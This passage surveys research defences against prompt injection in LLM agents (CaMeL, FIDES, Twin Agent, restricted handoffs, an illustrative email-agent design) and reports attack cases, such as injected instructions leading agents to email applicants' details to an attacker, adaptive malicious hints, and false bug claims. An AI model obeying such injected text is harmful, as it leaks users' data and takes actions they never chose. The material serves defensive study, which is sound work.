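Utility drops partly because the actor has to write code for a tool's results before it has seen any, so testers have to describe the format of every result in advance. CaMeL's policies also reduce utility. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies on and off. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

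| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks almost in half and stopped very few attacks that the division alone would have let through. Garby and colleagues explain that there were so few because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. For example, an injection can't make a payment if the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. The policies matter mainly for the other 47 combinations, and an attacker who knew the system would concentrate on those.

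Even so, two attacks from the easy group succeeded with the policies off, both on a task that told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The actor never saw the attacker's text, but it wrote a program that went through the file and called the matching tool for each instruction, including the attacker's.

Another rerun found an even greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The competing defence completed 59.

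Garby and colleagues also built an agent, with a machine-checked proof that its tracking works. The agent lets the actor's program declare in advance that it will trust a particular value, for instance when the user has asked it to pay a bill from a file. With such declarations allowed, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels can't prevent this because they record only where an instruction came from and can't show whether the payment is honest.

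### Extending CaMeL to longer plans and several agents

CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when the program reaches that call. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. A program with no approval step might analyse an alert for an hour before the policy blocks the disconnection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the actor receives a description of that path and can repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

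A different problem arises when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies set. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction, and a coordinating agent had its reader summarize them. Both agents followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its actor read the injected instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

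Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They propose splitting each request into an instruction and data. The receiving actor reads the instruction but can use the data only by name, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything from a tool's results. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the two-part requests.

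The average combines very different results from the models. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may be due more to the weakness of the test's attacks than to the model. On a separate test of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The two-part requests lowered those two models' rate by less than one further point. Better models therefore seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data, though their completion rate still drops considerably.

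### Six patterns for agents that read strangers' text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs among six that follow the same principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What a stranger's text can still change |
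|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that one document |
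| Dual LLM | The actor uses the reader's answers only by name | Those answers |
| Code-then-execute | The actor writes a program before anything untrusted arrives, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context-minimization | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply, if the results contain a stranger's text |

Code-then-execute extends plan-then-execute by replacing the list of actions with a program. Context-minimization instead deals mainly with injections in the user's own request, which may include text copied from a website.

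Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that untrusted data should determine which actions an email assistant takes or in what order. That seems too optimistic, because some tasks depend on what an email says, such as moving a meeting if a supplier reports a delay.

CaMeL can handle part of the supplier task. The actor writes a program with a branch for each of the two possibilities, the reader answers yes or no, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. This doesn't work if the user says, "Do whatever my boss asks in this email," because the actor can't write a program for a request it isn't allowed to see. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that fixes software bugs. If its actor gets no information from the bug report, it has to guess what is wrong, so they let the reader pass on a few restricted kinds of answer.

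### Dividing an email agent in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a looser division, in which the actor reads what the reader writes. They used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message. From the contest's 461,640 submissions, they took 41,173 that had succeeded in its first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. Of these, 649 (2.83 per cent) succeeded against a single agent running gpt-5-mini on the open-source platform OpenClaw.

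They then tried the 649 successful attacks on three defences. The first left a single agent with all its tools but made it summarize the mail as structured output, with separate fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the text and any action items. The second split the agent into a reader, which could only store a summary, and an actor, which could fetch the summary and send mail but never saw the original message. The third combined the split with the structured output.

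| Task for the assistant | Attacks | Succeeded with structured output alone | Succeeded with two agents | Succeeded with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summarize 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Answer from 10 emails with a search system | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the attacker also wants a budget figure | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
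| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

Dividing the tools clearly helped much more than structuring the output. It is less certain that structuring the output helped once the tools were divided, because the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The true success rate may also be above zero, even though none of the 649 attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 0.46 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, since (1 − 0.0046)<sup>649</sup> ≈ 0.05.

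In the full version, injected content got into the reader's summary in 63.7 per cent of cases. A small program searched the summaries for email addresses, pieces of tool calls and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but Cheng and Tsao had set it to record matches without blocking them. The actor therefore often received part of the attack, though it didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao argue that the defence doesn't depend on how the model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending mail, but the actor has that tool and could have obeyed an order in a summary.

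Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't try adaptive attacks. The contestants had written their texts to persuade one model, not to get through a summary and then persuade a second. An attacker who knew the design could try to get an order into the "action items" field, which lists what the actor needs to do. The result is therefore weaker evidence than CaMeL's design offers, because CaMeL's actor never reads the reader's words.

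The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. Cheng and Tsao never tried the other 22,250 attacks, which had failed against the single agent, on the divided one. They also don't report utility, so the experiment doesn't show how well the divided agent did its ordinary work.

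### What a hijacked reader can still decide

If the model that takes the actions never sees what the model reading untrusted text writes, a stranger who wrote some of that text can't add an action to the plan. But the stranger may still choose any value that the reading model returns, and a policy stops only the uses that somebody thought to forbid. If Alice asks for the venue's address, she can't tell from any label whether the stranger gave the right one.

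When a program has branches, an attacker can also influence which one runs. Foerster and colleagues studied this with agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. Their actor has to plan for many things it can't see, such as a website's request to accept cookies, and about half the steps in a typical plan are alternatives that never run. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The reader reports a cookie notice, the program follows its branch for closing one, and the click opens the attacker's website. Policies help little because a click, unlike "send email", has no fixed meaning. With this design, the strongest models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance.

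A reader can also leak secrets if it reads them together with untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to answer an email with information from other recent messages. If an attacker sent that email, an injection in it could make the reader hide extra private details in the reply, using characters that don't show on the screen. The actor would then send those details to the attacker, because the attacker is the reply's correct recipient.

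Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines precisely when such a disclosure counts as a leak. He compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same limits but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if injections don't let an attacker distinguish any two values of the user's data that they couldn't also distinguish by sending mail to the imaginary agent. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar isn't a leak, because an ordinary request would have obtained it too, but one that obtains a password reset code is. This definition is close to Bernstein's total-compromise test but covers only leaks, so sending Bob a false address doesn't violate it.

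Dongol also proves that a simpler defence works against leaks when each injection can make only one tool call and the attacker sees only the messages that get through, not their timing. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. OpenSSH's child process follows the same rule. An assistant that only summarizes mail can work this way with a single model, but one that has to send a reply afterwards can't.

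Dongol assumes that, in a two-model system, an attacker who controls the reader can make its answer depend on everything it receives, including secrets. The harness should therefore give the reader only what the question requires. To find the venue's address, the reader needs only the stranger's email. If Alice wants the addresses from ten emails, the harness can start a fresh reader for each one, as in the map-reduce pattern, so that no sender can change or learn what another wrote. Bernstein's advice to merge data from different sources as late as possible has the same purpose.

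## What may the reading model pass to the acting model?

An actor that never learns what a stranger wrote can still forward an address from the stranger's email, but it can't fix a bug that the stranger reported. *Twin Agent* describes a test on 232 bugs from public software projects. An actor that received nothing from the bug reports fixed none of the bugs. An ordinary agent that read the reports fixed 61.2 per cent, but when the testers hid an instruction in a report, it followed the instruction 97 per cent of the time.

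The reading model has to tell the acting model something, in a form useful to the acting model but not to an attacker. Researchers have tried restricting the reading model to numbers and fixed choices, limiting the length of its messages, and labelling every piece of data with its origin.

### Numbers and fixed choices

Jacob and colleagues let the reading model give the acting model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the programmer wrote in advance, none of which can contain a written instruction. The reading model can still store free text under a name for the tools to use, as in Willison's design, but the acting model never sees that text.

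Suppose Alice asks her assistant to arrange a meeting with Bob by email. In the undefended version, one model has both Alice's calendar and Bob's replies in its context. The testers had Bob claim to be a trusted person and say he first needed the week's calendar, including every event description. The assistant leaked private details in 63 per cent of the email threads.

In the divided version, the reader turns Bob's emails into a list of the times he suggested. The calendar covers seven days, with nine one-hour slots a day between 8:00 and 17:00, so each item must be one of 63 slots. Anything else Bob says about the meeting, such as the place, goes into a hidden variable. The actor compares the list with Alice's calendar and either books a slot or proposes other times. If it proposes times, a separate model that has never seen Bob's emails writes the reply. Bob's request for the calendar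 can't reach the actor because it can't be written as a time slot.

Jacob and colleagues built two more agents this way. One shops online and has to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. The reader scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The actor sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. The other agent fixes bugs. Its reader chooses the type of bug from a list and points to suspicious code by file number and line number. Another model uses this to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the bug report then picks one, but may return only the plan's number.

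| Agent | Model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Undefended | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Restricted types | 22.4% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | Undefended | 90.0% | 63.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | Restricted types | 91.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Restricted types | 45.0% | 0% |

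The restrictions did not hurt performance in the first two cases, where the actor needed little more than a time or a rating. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, because people explain bugs in sentences, and a file number with a bug type leaves out most of the explanation. The format was also hard to design, and Jacob and colleagues settled on it only after considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

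A test that ends with the booking would miss another weakness in the calendar agent. When the agent books the meeting, it copies Bob's description of it into Alice's calendar, which the actor reads. The next time Alice asks for a meeting, the actor's context may therefore include Bob's words as part of Alice's own data. To prevent this, the harness has to keep a record of where the description came from.

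### Labels that stay with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps such a record. Like CaMeL, FIDES labels each piece of data. Its labels show whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

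The harness checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Another allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. The second rule limits what a recipient can learn from a message, though it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send one.

CaMeL's actor writes its whole program in advance, but the actor in FIDES works step by step and may look at a hidden value whenever it needs to. Doing so makes its context untrusted, and the harness then refuses actions that require a trusted context. To avoid this where possible, FIDES hides only the data that would make the context untrusted. For example, the actor might see when an email arrived while the body stays hidden.

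FIDES can also record what type of answer the reader gave. It ranks the types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A rule can accept an untrusted yes where it would reject an untrusted sentence. Suppose Alice wants a calendar event if any of her last three emails asks for a meeting:

1. The actor fetches the emails, and the harness hides their text.
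2. The actor asks the reader whether they contain a meeting request. The reader must answer yes or no.
3. The actor looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the actor has the reader extract the date, time and participants into a hidden variable.
5. The actor passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The senders influence the actor's decision through a single bit, but they have more influence over the event because the reader takes its details from their text. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can also make a reader return an empty summary, which the actor would then send on. A stricter rule could require trusted contents as well as a trusted decision, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of a stranger's mail.

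FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks need them. With the label checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, but the simple agent completed far fewer tasks because it read everything and its context soon became untrusted. Its completion rate fell from 75 to 37 per cent on office tasks, where FIDES with the checks on completed 59 per cent. On workplace chat it fell from 93.3 to 20 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for FIDES.

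The attacks failed partly because of how the testers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every field the test would attack. A programmer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden, but the amount was labelled trusted, and the agent changed the password because the amount was high. In a real account, an attacker could choose that amount by sending the payment.

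Labels can also reduce how often an agent asks for permission. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals that agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent that asked before every action with consequences needed 48.2 approvals on average. The same agent needed 32.4 when it asked only if the labels didn't show that such an action was safe, and FIDES needed 18.8.

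Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose actor is given the rules and can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if a stranger has added an eleventh item, the user has endorsed that too. The experiment assumed that people would recognize and stop every attack, which seems optimistic given how readily users of Claude Code approve requests.

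### Hints of a hundred characters

*Twin Agent* tries a looser rule than restricted types, limiting the length of what the reading model may pass to the acting model. It reports that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, while the acting model often needs only one or two facts to choose its next step. A length limit might therefore block an attack while still letting those facts through.

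The reader sees the bug report and everything the actor has done so far. At each step it works out which command it would run next, and whether the actor could choose the same command without further help. If not, the reader writes a hint of at most 100 characters. The harness cuts or blocks longer hints, and a separate model blocks hints that look like injections. The actor's instructions also include a warning that hints are untrusted. The actor then runs one command, and both models see the result.

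The reading model saves space by passing only what the acting model is missing at that moment, instead of summarizing the report.

| Test | Model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Reader and actor, no handoff | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 100-character hints | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
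| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200-character hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 100-character hints | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100-character hints | 93.3% | 3.3% |

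The difference between 61.2 and 62.5 per cent on bug fixing is three bugs, so the hints probably did not affect utility. Restricted types had lowered the bug-fixing agent's utility by 23 percentage points with the same model. The two tests used different selections from the same collection of bugs, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL because Hu and colleagues gave its actor three attempts at a working program, instead of the usual ten, to save computing. CaMeL's designers had reported about 35 per cent with ten attempts, still far below the result for hints.

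AgentDojo's overall figure also obscures a large loss on the workplace chat tasks, which run on a simulated version of Slack. Utility there fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent, or from 19 of the 21 tasks to 14, but gains in travel and banking offset the loss. Greater dependence on what strangers write does not seem to explain the drop, because by Costa and colleagues' classification, the share of tasks whose steps depend on the data is about the same in banking, where the hints helped.

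The attackers' texts in these tests were fixed, but Hu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. A model wrote a malicious hint and revised it up to 100 times, based on how the acting model and the injection detector responded. They then put one of the 20 resulting hints into each bug report, with an order to the reading model to copy it word for word.

The reader obeyed the attacker every time. The actor never obeyed the reader's hints in single trials, but it carried out the attacker's command in 11 of 232 whole bug-fixing runs, or 4.7 per cent. The detector had let a malicious hint through in 57 runs, so the attack succeeded in about one in five of those. When Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 runs five times each, the attack didn't succeed again. They conclude that the failures were largely due to chance, but a stranger who files more bug reports has more opportunities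 to succeed.

A determined attacker would probably do better than 4.7 per cent. The attacking model trained only against the actor's next reply, because training on whole runs would have required too many resources. It also put its whole attack into a single hint, but the reader can send a hint at every step, so an attacker could spread an order over several.

The hints roughly double the cost of fixing a bug. Longer hints increased both utility and the attacker's success, so no length is best for both utility and security. Hu and colleagues say the design offers no formal guarantee.

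### How much fits into a handoff

If a handoff can take *N* different values, it carries at most log₂ *N* bits. One of the calendar's 63 slots carries log₂ 63 ≈ 6 bits. An ordinary English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so a hint of 100 characters carries up to

100 × log₂ 95 ≈ 657 bits

If the harness allows other alphabets and symbols, the limit is higher.

| Handoff | Most bits it can carry |
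|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 |
| One of 63 time slots | 6 |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 7 |
| A list of ten time slots | 60 |
| A bug type and five pieces of code, in a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines | About 170 |
| A hint of 100 characters | 657 |

An attacker who wants the actor to do something has to specify what. A 20-character email address takes up to 131 bits, so a single time slot can't hold an address to send Alice's calendar to. The actor can react to a slot in only 63 ways, and a programmer can check that all of them are harmless. A 100-character hint has enough room for an order, since the command that deletes a file can be ten characters long. Whether the order works then depends on whether the actor refuses it.

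The type of data matters as well as the number of bits. A whole number with 200 digits carries 664 bits, slightly more than the hint, but it is much safer than a sentence because nothing leads a model to read it as words, just as nothing leads the programs that read qmail's internal files to treat part of an address as a command. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists, in case a model decodes a long one into text, but they put no general limit on the size of numbers. The same risk is a reason to give every number a range, as their shopping agent does.

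Limiting the number of bits the reader can pass to the actor doesn't prevent false answers. If Bob suggested Friday at 15:00 and a hijacked reader returns Thursday at 10:00, the false answer takes the same number of bits as the true one. Even one false bit can do a lot of damage. If it indicates that Alice's manager has approved an invoice, it can cost her the whole amount. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception.

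The most instructive attack on Twin Agent also used a lie. In the failed run that Hu and colleagues print, the hint contained a false claim that a file wouldn't load because a certain string was missing from its end. It didn't order the actor to do anything. The actor checked the file and searched the project for a rule that required the string, then added it anyway, as the attacker wanted. An attacker can get an agent whose job is to repair faults to do many things by inventing the right fault.

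Bernstein's total-compromise test helps decide which of the reader's lies matter. Bob may suggest any time he likes, so he gains nothing by hijacking a reader that can only report the times he suggests. A reviewer likewise gains nothing by hijacking the reader of their own review, and taking the median keeps one reviewer from outweighing the rest. But a supplier has no right to decide whether Alice's manager approved an invoice, so no format makes it safe to ask a reader of the supplier's email about the approval. The harness should look it up in Alice's own records.

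### Trusting a message because it is internal

The two flaws that gave attackers root through OpenSMTPD in 2020 arose because code with high privileges trusted what another part of the server passed to it. CERT/CC's *OpenSMTPD vulnerable to local privilege escalation and remote code execution* (2020) explains that, in the first flaw, when an address had an invalid name and no domain, the checking function added a domain instead of rejecting the address, which made the dangerous address look more complete.

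A reading model does much the same to a stranger's text when it turns a rambling email into a tidy list of facts and action items in the assistant's own style. In its May 2026 article, Anthropic says that sub-agents, models to which a main agent gives part of its work, can be useful for isolating untrusted content. But it warns that attackers gain a new way in if the main agent trusts the sub-agents' reports more than it would trust the original text because the reports came from "us".

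Postfix avoids this by having the receiving program protect itself. A mailing-list post, *I used to consider OpenSMTPD to be highly secure, until CVE-2020-8794*, argues that neither OpenSMTPD attack would work on Postfix even if the attacker already controlled one of its unprivileged processes. By the post's account, the first attack would fail because Postfix normally delivers mail without the shell, and when it does use the shell, its delivery program filters the text itself. The post argues from Postfix's design and doesn't report a test, but its argument fits what Venema wrote about treating internal messages as gossip.

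Agent software often lacks such a check. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested four popular frameworks for building agents, all with the small model gpt-4o-mini. In one experiment, a component with no tools decoded a scrambled text that contained an instruction to create a file, and the software automatically passed the result to a component that could create files. The second component created the file in all four frameworks, though in one it used the wrong filename.

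A structured handoff also failed when its fields could hold a request. In another experiment, a project summary contained an order to read a protected file, along with a reason and a claim to administrator's authority. The first agent filled in a form with the action, the file, the reason and the claimed authority. The second agent then read the file and disclosed the secret in all four frameworks. When Lazer and colleagues added a step that checked whether the first agent was entitled to request such an action, the attack failed in all four. A stronger model might have refused some of these orders, but the check works whichever model is used. The form failed because it let a stranger propose an action. Jacob and colleagues' calendar list avoids this by letting a stranger choose only a time.

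Verifying which component sent a message doesn't solve the problem. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied main agents that each had four sub-agents, one of which pursued a risky goal. When another sub-agent's answer contradicted the risky one, the main agent still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72 per cent of cases across 16 combinations of model and harness. When the researchers reversed the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the main agent's model family, the share of tasks in which the main agent obtained the risky answer rose from 25.9 to 74.6 per cent. In some of the paper's examples, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole rise.

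They then tried proving to the main agent that the labels were genuine. With the one model they tested, harm at the end of the tasks increased in all three harnesses, though the increase was tiny in one. Hiding the labels helped more consistently. A genuine label shows which model wrote an answer, but that model may still be repeating a stranger's lie. FIDES instead labels the answer according to the data it came from, so what the reader reports about an untrusted email stays untrusted, even though the reader is part of the user's own system.

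## How would these lessons shape an agent that handles email?

These lessons suggest an agent in which no component that reads a stranger's words can send mail, and in which ordinary code checks every action before it happens. The design below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole, though researchers have tested several of its ideas separately.

Suppose Alice has twenty new messages and tells her assistant to book the meetings people ask for, answer the common questions, and forward suppliers' invoices to her accountant, Carol. One message comes from an attacker who wants the assistant to send an outside address a contract that Bob attached to a different message, and to mark Bob's message as read so that Alice overlooks it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list hiding mail among an attacker's possible goals, and *Agent Against Agent* (2026) includes an advertising email written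 to make an assistant mark an urgent message from someone else as read.

### The six parts

1. The fetcher copies the raw messages from the mail server, along with the sender's address that the server reports for each. It doesn't decode them, because decoding email takes complicated code, like the header parser that gave strangers root through sendmail.
2. A fresh reader handles each message. It is a confined process that decodes one message, shows the text to a model and has the model fill in a form.
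3. The queue stores the completed forms, which are the handoffs, together with any attachments.
4. The actor, a second model, sees Alice's request, the forms and a list of her free hours. It proposes actions, such as booking a certain hour for message 6.
5. The checker, which is ordinary code, compares each proposal with fixed rules.
6. The sender carries out approved actions. It alone holds the credential for sending mail and changing the calendar.

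The form might look like this:

```
message:     1 to 20 (filled in by the harness)
sender:      a name from Alice's address book, or "unknown" (harness)
kind:        meeting, invoice, common question, or other
times:       up to three of the week's 63 one-hour slots
attachment:  0 to 9
question:    0 to 20, from Alice's list of prepared answers
```

The actor never sees the sender's address or the subject line, because a stranger chooses both and either could contain an instruction. The four fields the reader fills in carry about 28 bits, far too few to hold an arbitrary email address. The actor sees free hours instead of the calendar, since event descriptions may contain text from earlier emails.

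| Part | What it reads | What it holds | What it outputs | The worst it can do if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The mailbox | A login that can only read mail | Raw messages with their senders' addresses | Read all the mail, hide messages and invent false ones |
| Reader | One message | No credentials and no tools | One form and that message's attachments | Misreport that message |
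| Queue | Forms and attachments | The stored copies | Forms for the actor, attachments for the sender | Alter or swap any report or attachment |
| Actor | Alice's request, the forms and her free hours | No credentials | Proposed actions | Make bad choices among the actions the rules allow |
| Checker | Proposals and senders' addresses | The rules | Approved actions | Approve sending anything in the queue to anybody |
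| Sender | Approved actions and the attachments they name | The credential for mail and calendar | Mail and calendar entries | Send anything it can read to anybody in Alice's name |

The design deliberately gives the two models the least power and four pieces of ordinary code the most, because programmers can keep that code short and repair its bugs permanently. A reader is close to one of Bernstein's single-source transformations, since someone who can make it misreport a message could have written a different message instead. This does not hold when a message contains text from two people. If Bob forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's words may change how the reader reports Bob's.

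### What happens to the hostile message

In a single agent, all twenty messages enter one context, and the model that reads them can also forward and mark mail. It may refuse the hostile orders. In *ClawSafety* (2026), researchers hid one hostile email among 14 to 20 ordinary ones, and their attacks succeeded consistently only after five generations of failed designs. The agent they tested compared suspicious values with other files and always rejected mail from unknown addresses, so they had to imitate trusted senders. But if the model obeys, the harness sends Bob's contract to the attacker and marks his message as read.

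Suppose the engineers move the mailbox password into a proxy, so that neither the model nor its code can read it. The attacker can no longer steal the password and use it later. But the contract still goes out, because the model is allowed to forward mail and the proxy adds the password to each of its requests.

In the full design, the hostile message reaches a reader that sees nothing else. Even an attacker who fully controls that reader can't pass on an outside address or an order about Bob's message, because the form has no field for either. The reader can falsely report a meeting request or an invoice. If it reports an invoice, the actor may propose forwarding the attacker's attachment to Carol, but the checker refuses because the sender isn't one of Alice's suppliers. Bob's contract stays where it is, and no part of the assistant has a command for marking mail as read.

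This defense doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the same approach to a similar email, blocking the injection's intended effects instead of trying to detect the injection. Its architecture also records what the agent proposed, so that an auditor can find the hostile message afterwards. Alice's checker could log its refusals for the same purpose.

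The design does not stop ordinary fraud. A criminal who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox can send Carol a false invoice through Alice's assistant without injecting anything. Carol may trust it more because Alice's address forwarded it, so she still has to confirm any change of bank details by another route.

### Why every message needs its own reader

Giving one reader all twenty messages and asking for twenty forms would use less compute, but the reader could then follow instructions in the hostile message to classify Bob's message as "other" or change the time he suggested. Every form would still be valid, so the harness would accept them all.

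Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured this kind of interference. They put five unrelated questions into one prompt and added to one of them an instruction meant to alter all the answers, for example by adding a link or changing the result of a calculation. On average, the attack succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 69.8 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten questions per prompt, both rates fell by less than one percentage point, so a larger batch does little to reduce the effect of a hostile message.

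Telling the model to treat each question independently cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate to below 2 per cent but did little for smaller models. Today's models probably resist better than those of 2024. If each message has its own reader, message 14 can't affect the report on message 3, even with a weak model, because no reader sees both. Alice pays for twenty model calls instead of one, each with its own copy of the instructions, but the job is simple enough for a small, cheap model, and the calls can run at the same time.

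*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also uses temporary readers. Its system creates a copy of the agent to inspect untrusted data, and the copy may return only a value from a fixed set. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and utility ranged from 64.2 to 91 per cent. The copy starts with the main agent's full context, which may include private data, whereas Alice's readers start with one message each and so have no other person's mail to leak.

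### Checking an action before it happens

The checker needs only a few rules:

- A reply goes to the address the message came from and uses one of Alice's prepared answers or a standard sentence about a meeting time.
- An attachment goes only to Carol, and only if it came from a supplier in Alice's address book.
- A meeting takes one free hour and includes nobody but Alice and the person who asked for it.

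*Environment Steering* (2026) gives a similar rule for email. The agent may write only to the recipient named in the user's original task, and if it proposes another, it is told to try again. Checking the form of a proposal isn't enough, because an outside address is also a valid address. As Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, a schema checks the names and types of the fields but can't verify whether anyone with authority chose the values.

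The checker also has to account for what an action will read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A checker that tracks only what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. Forwarding an attachment has the same problem, so the checker must determine where the file came from before the sender opens it.

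In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a check of this kind for an agent that runs commands on Windows. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log later. The design resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of two keys, because the part that proposes a sensitive action can't also approve it.

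The planner can submit an action as a form containing an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to parse a command. The gate's approval includes a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes of the file that will run. The executor computes the digest again just before it runs the file, and accepts each approval only once.

Jing added both precautions after attacks succeeded. An early version checked only the description of the action, so the agent could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In two of seven tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. A later version let the agent reuse an approval. In Alice's assistant, the checker should therefore approve the finished message, including its recipients and attachments, and the sender should refuse it if anything has changed. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the queue could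 replace an approved invoice with Bob's contract.

The benchmark has 313 cases. The attack rates below come from 117 attempts to get a disguised forbidden command past the gate, and the refusals come from 54 ordinary tasks.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
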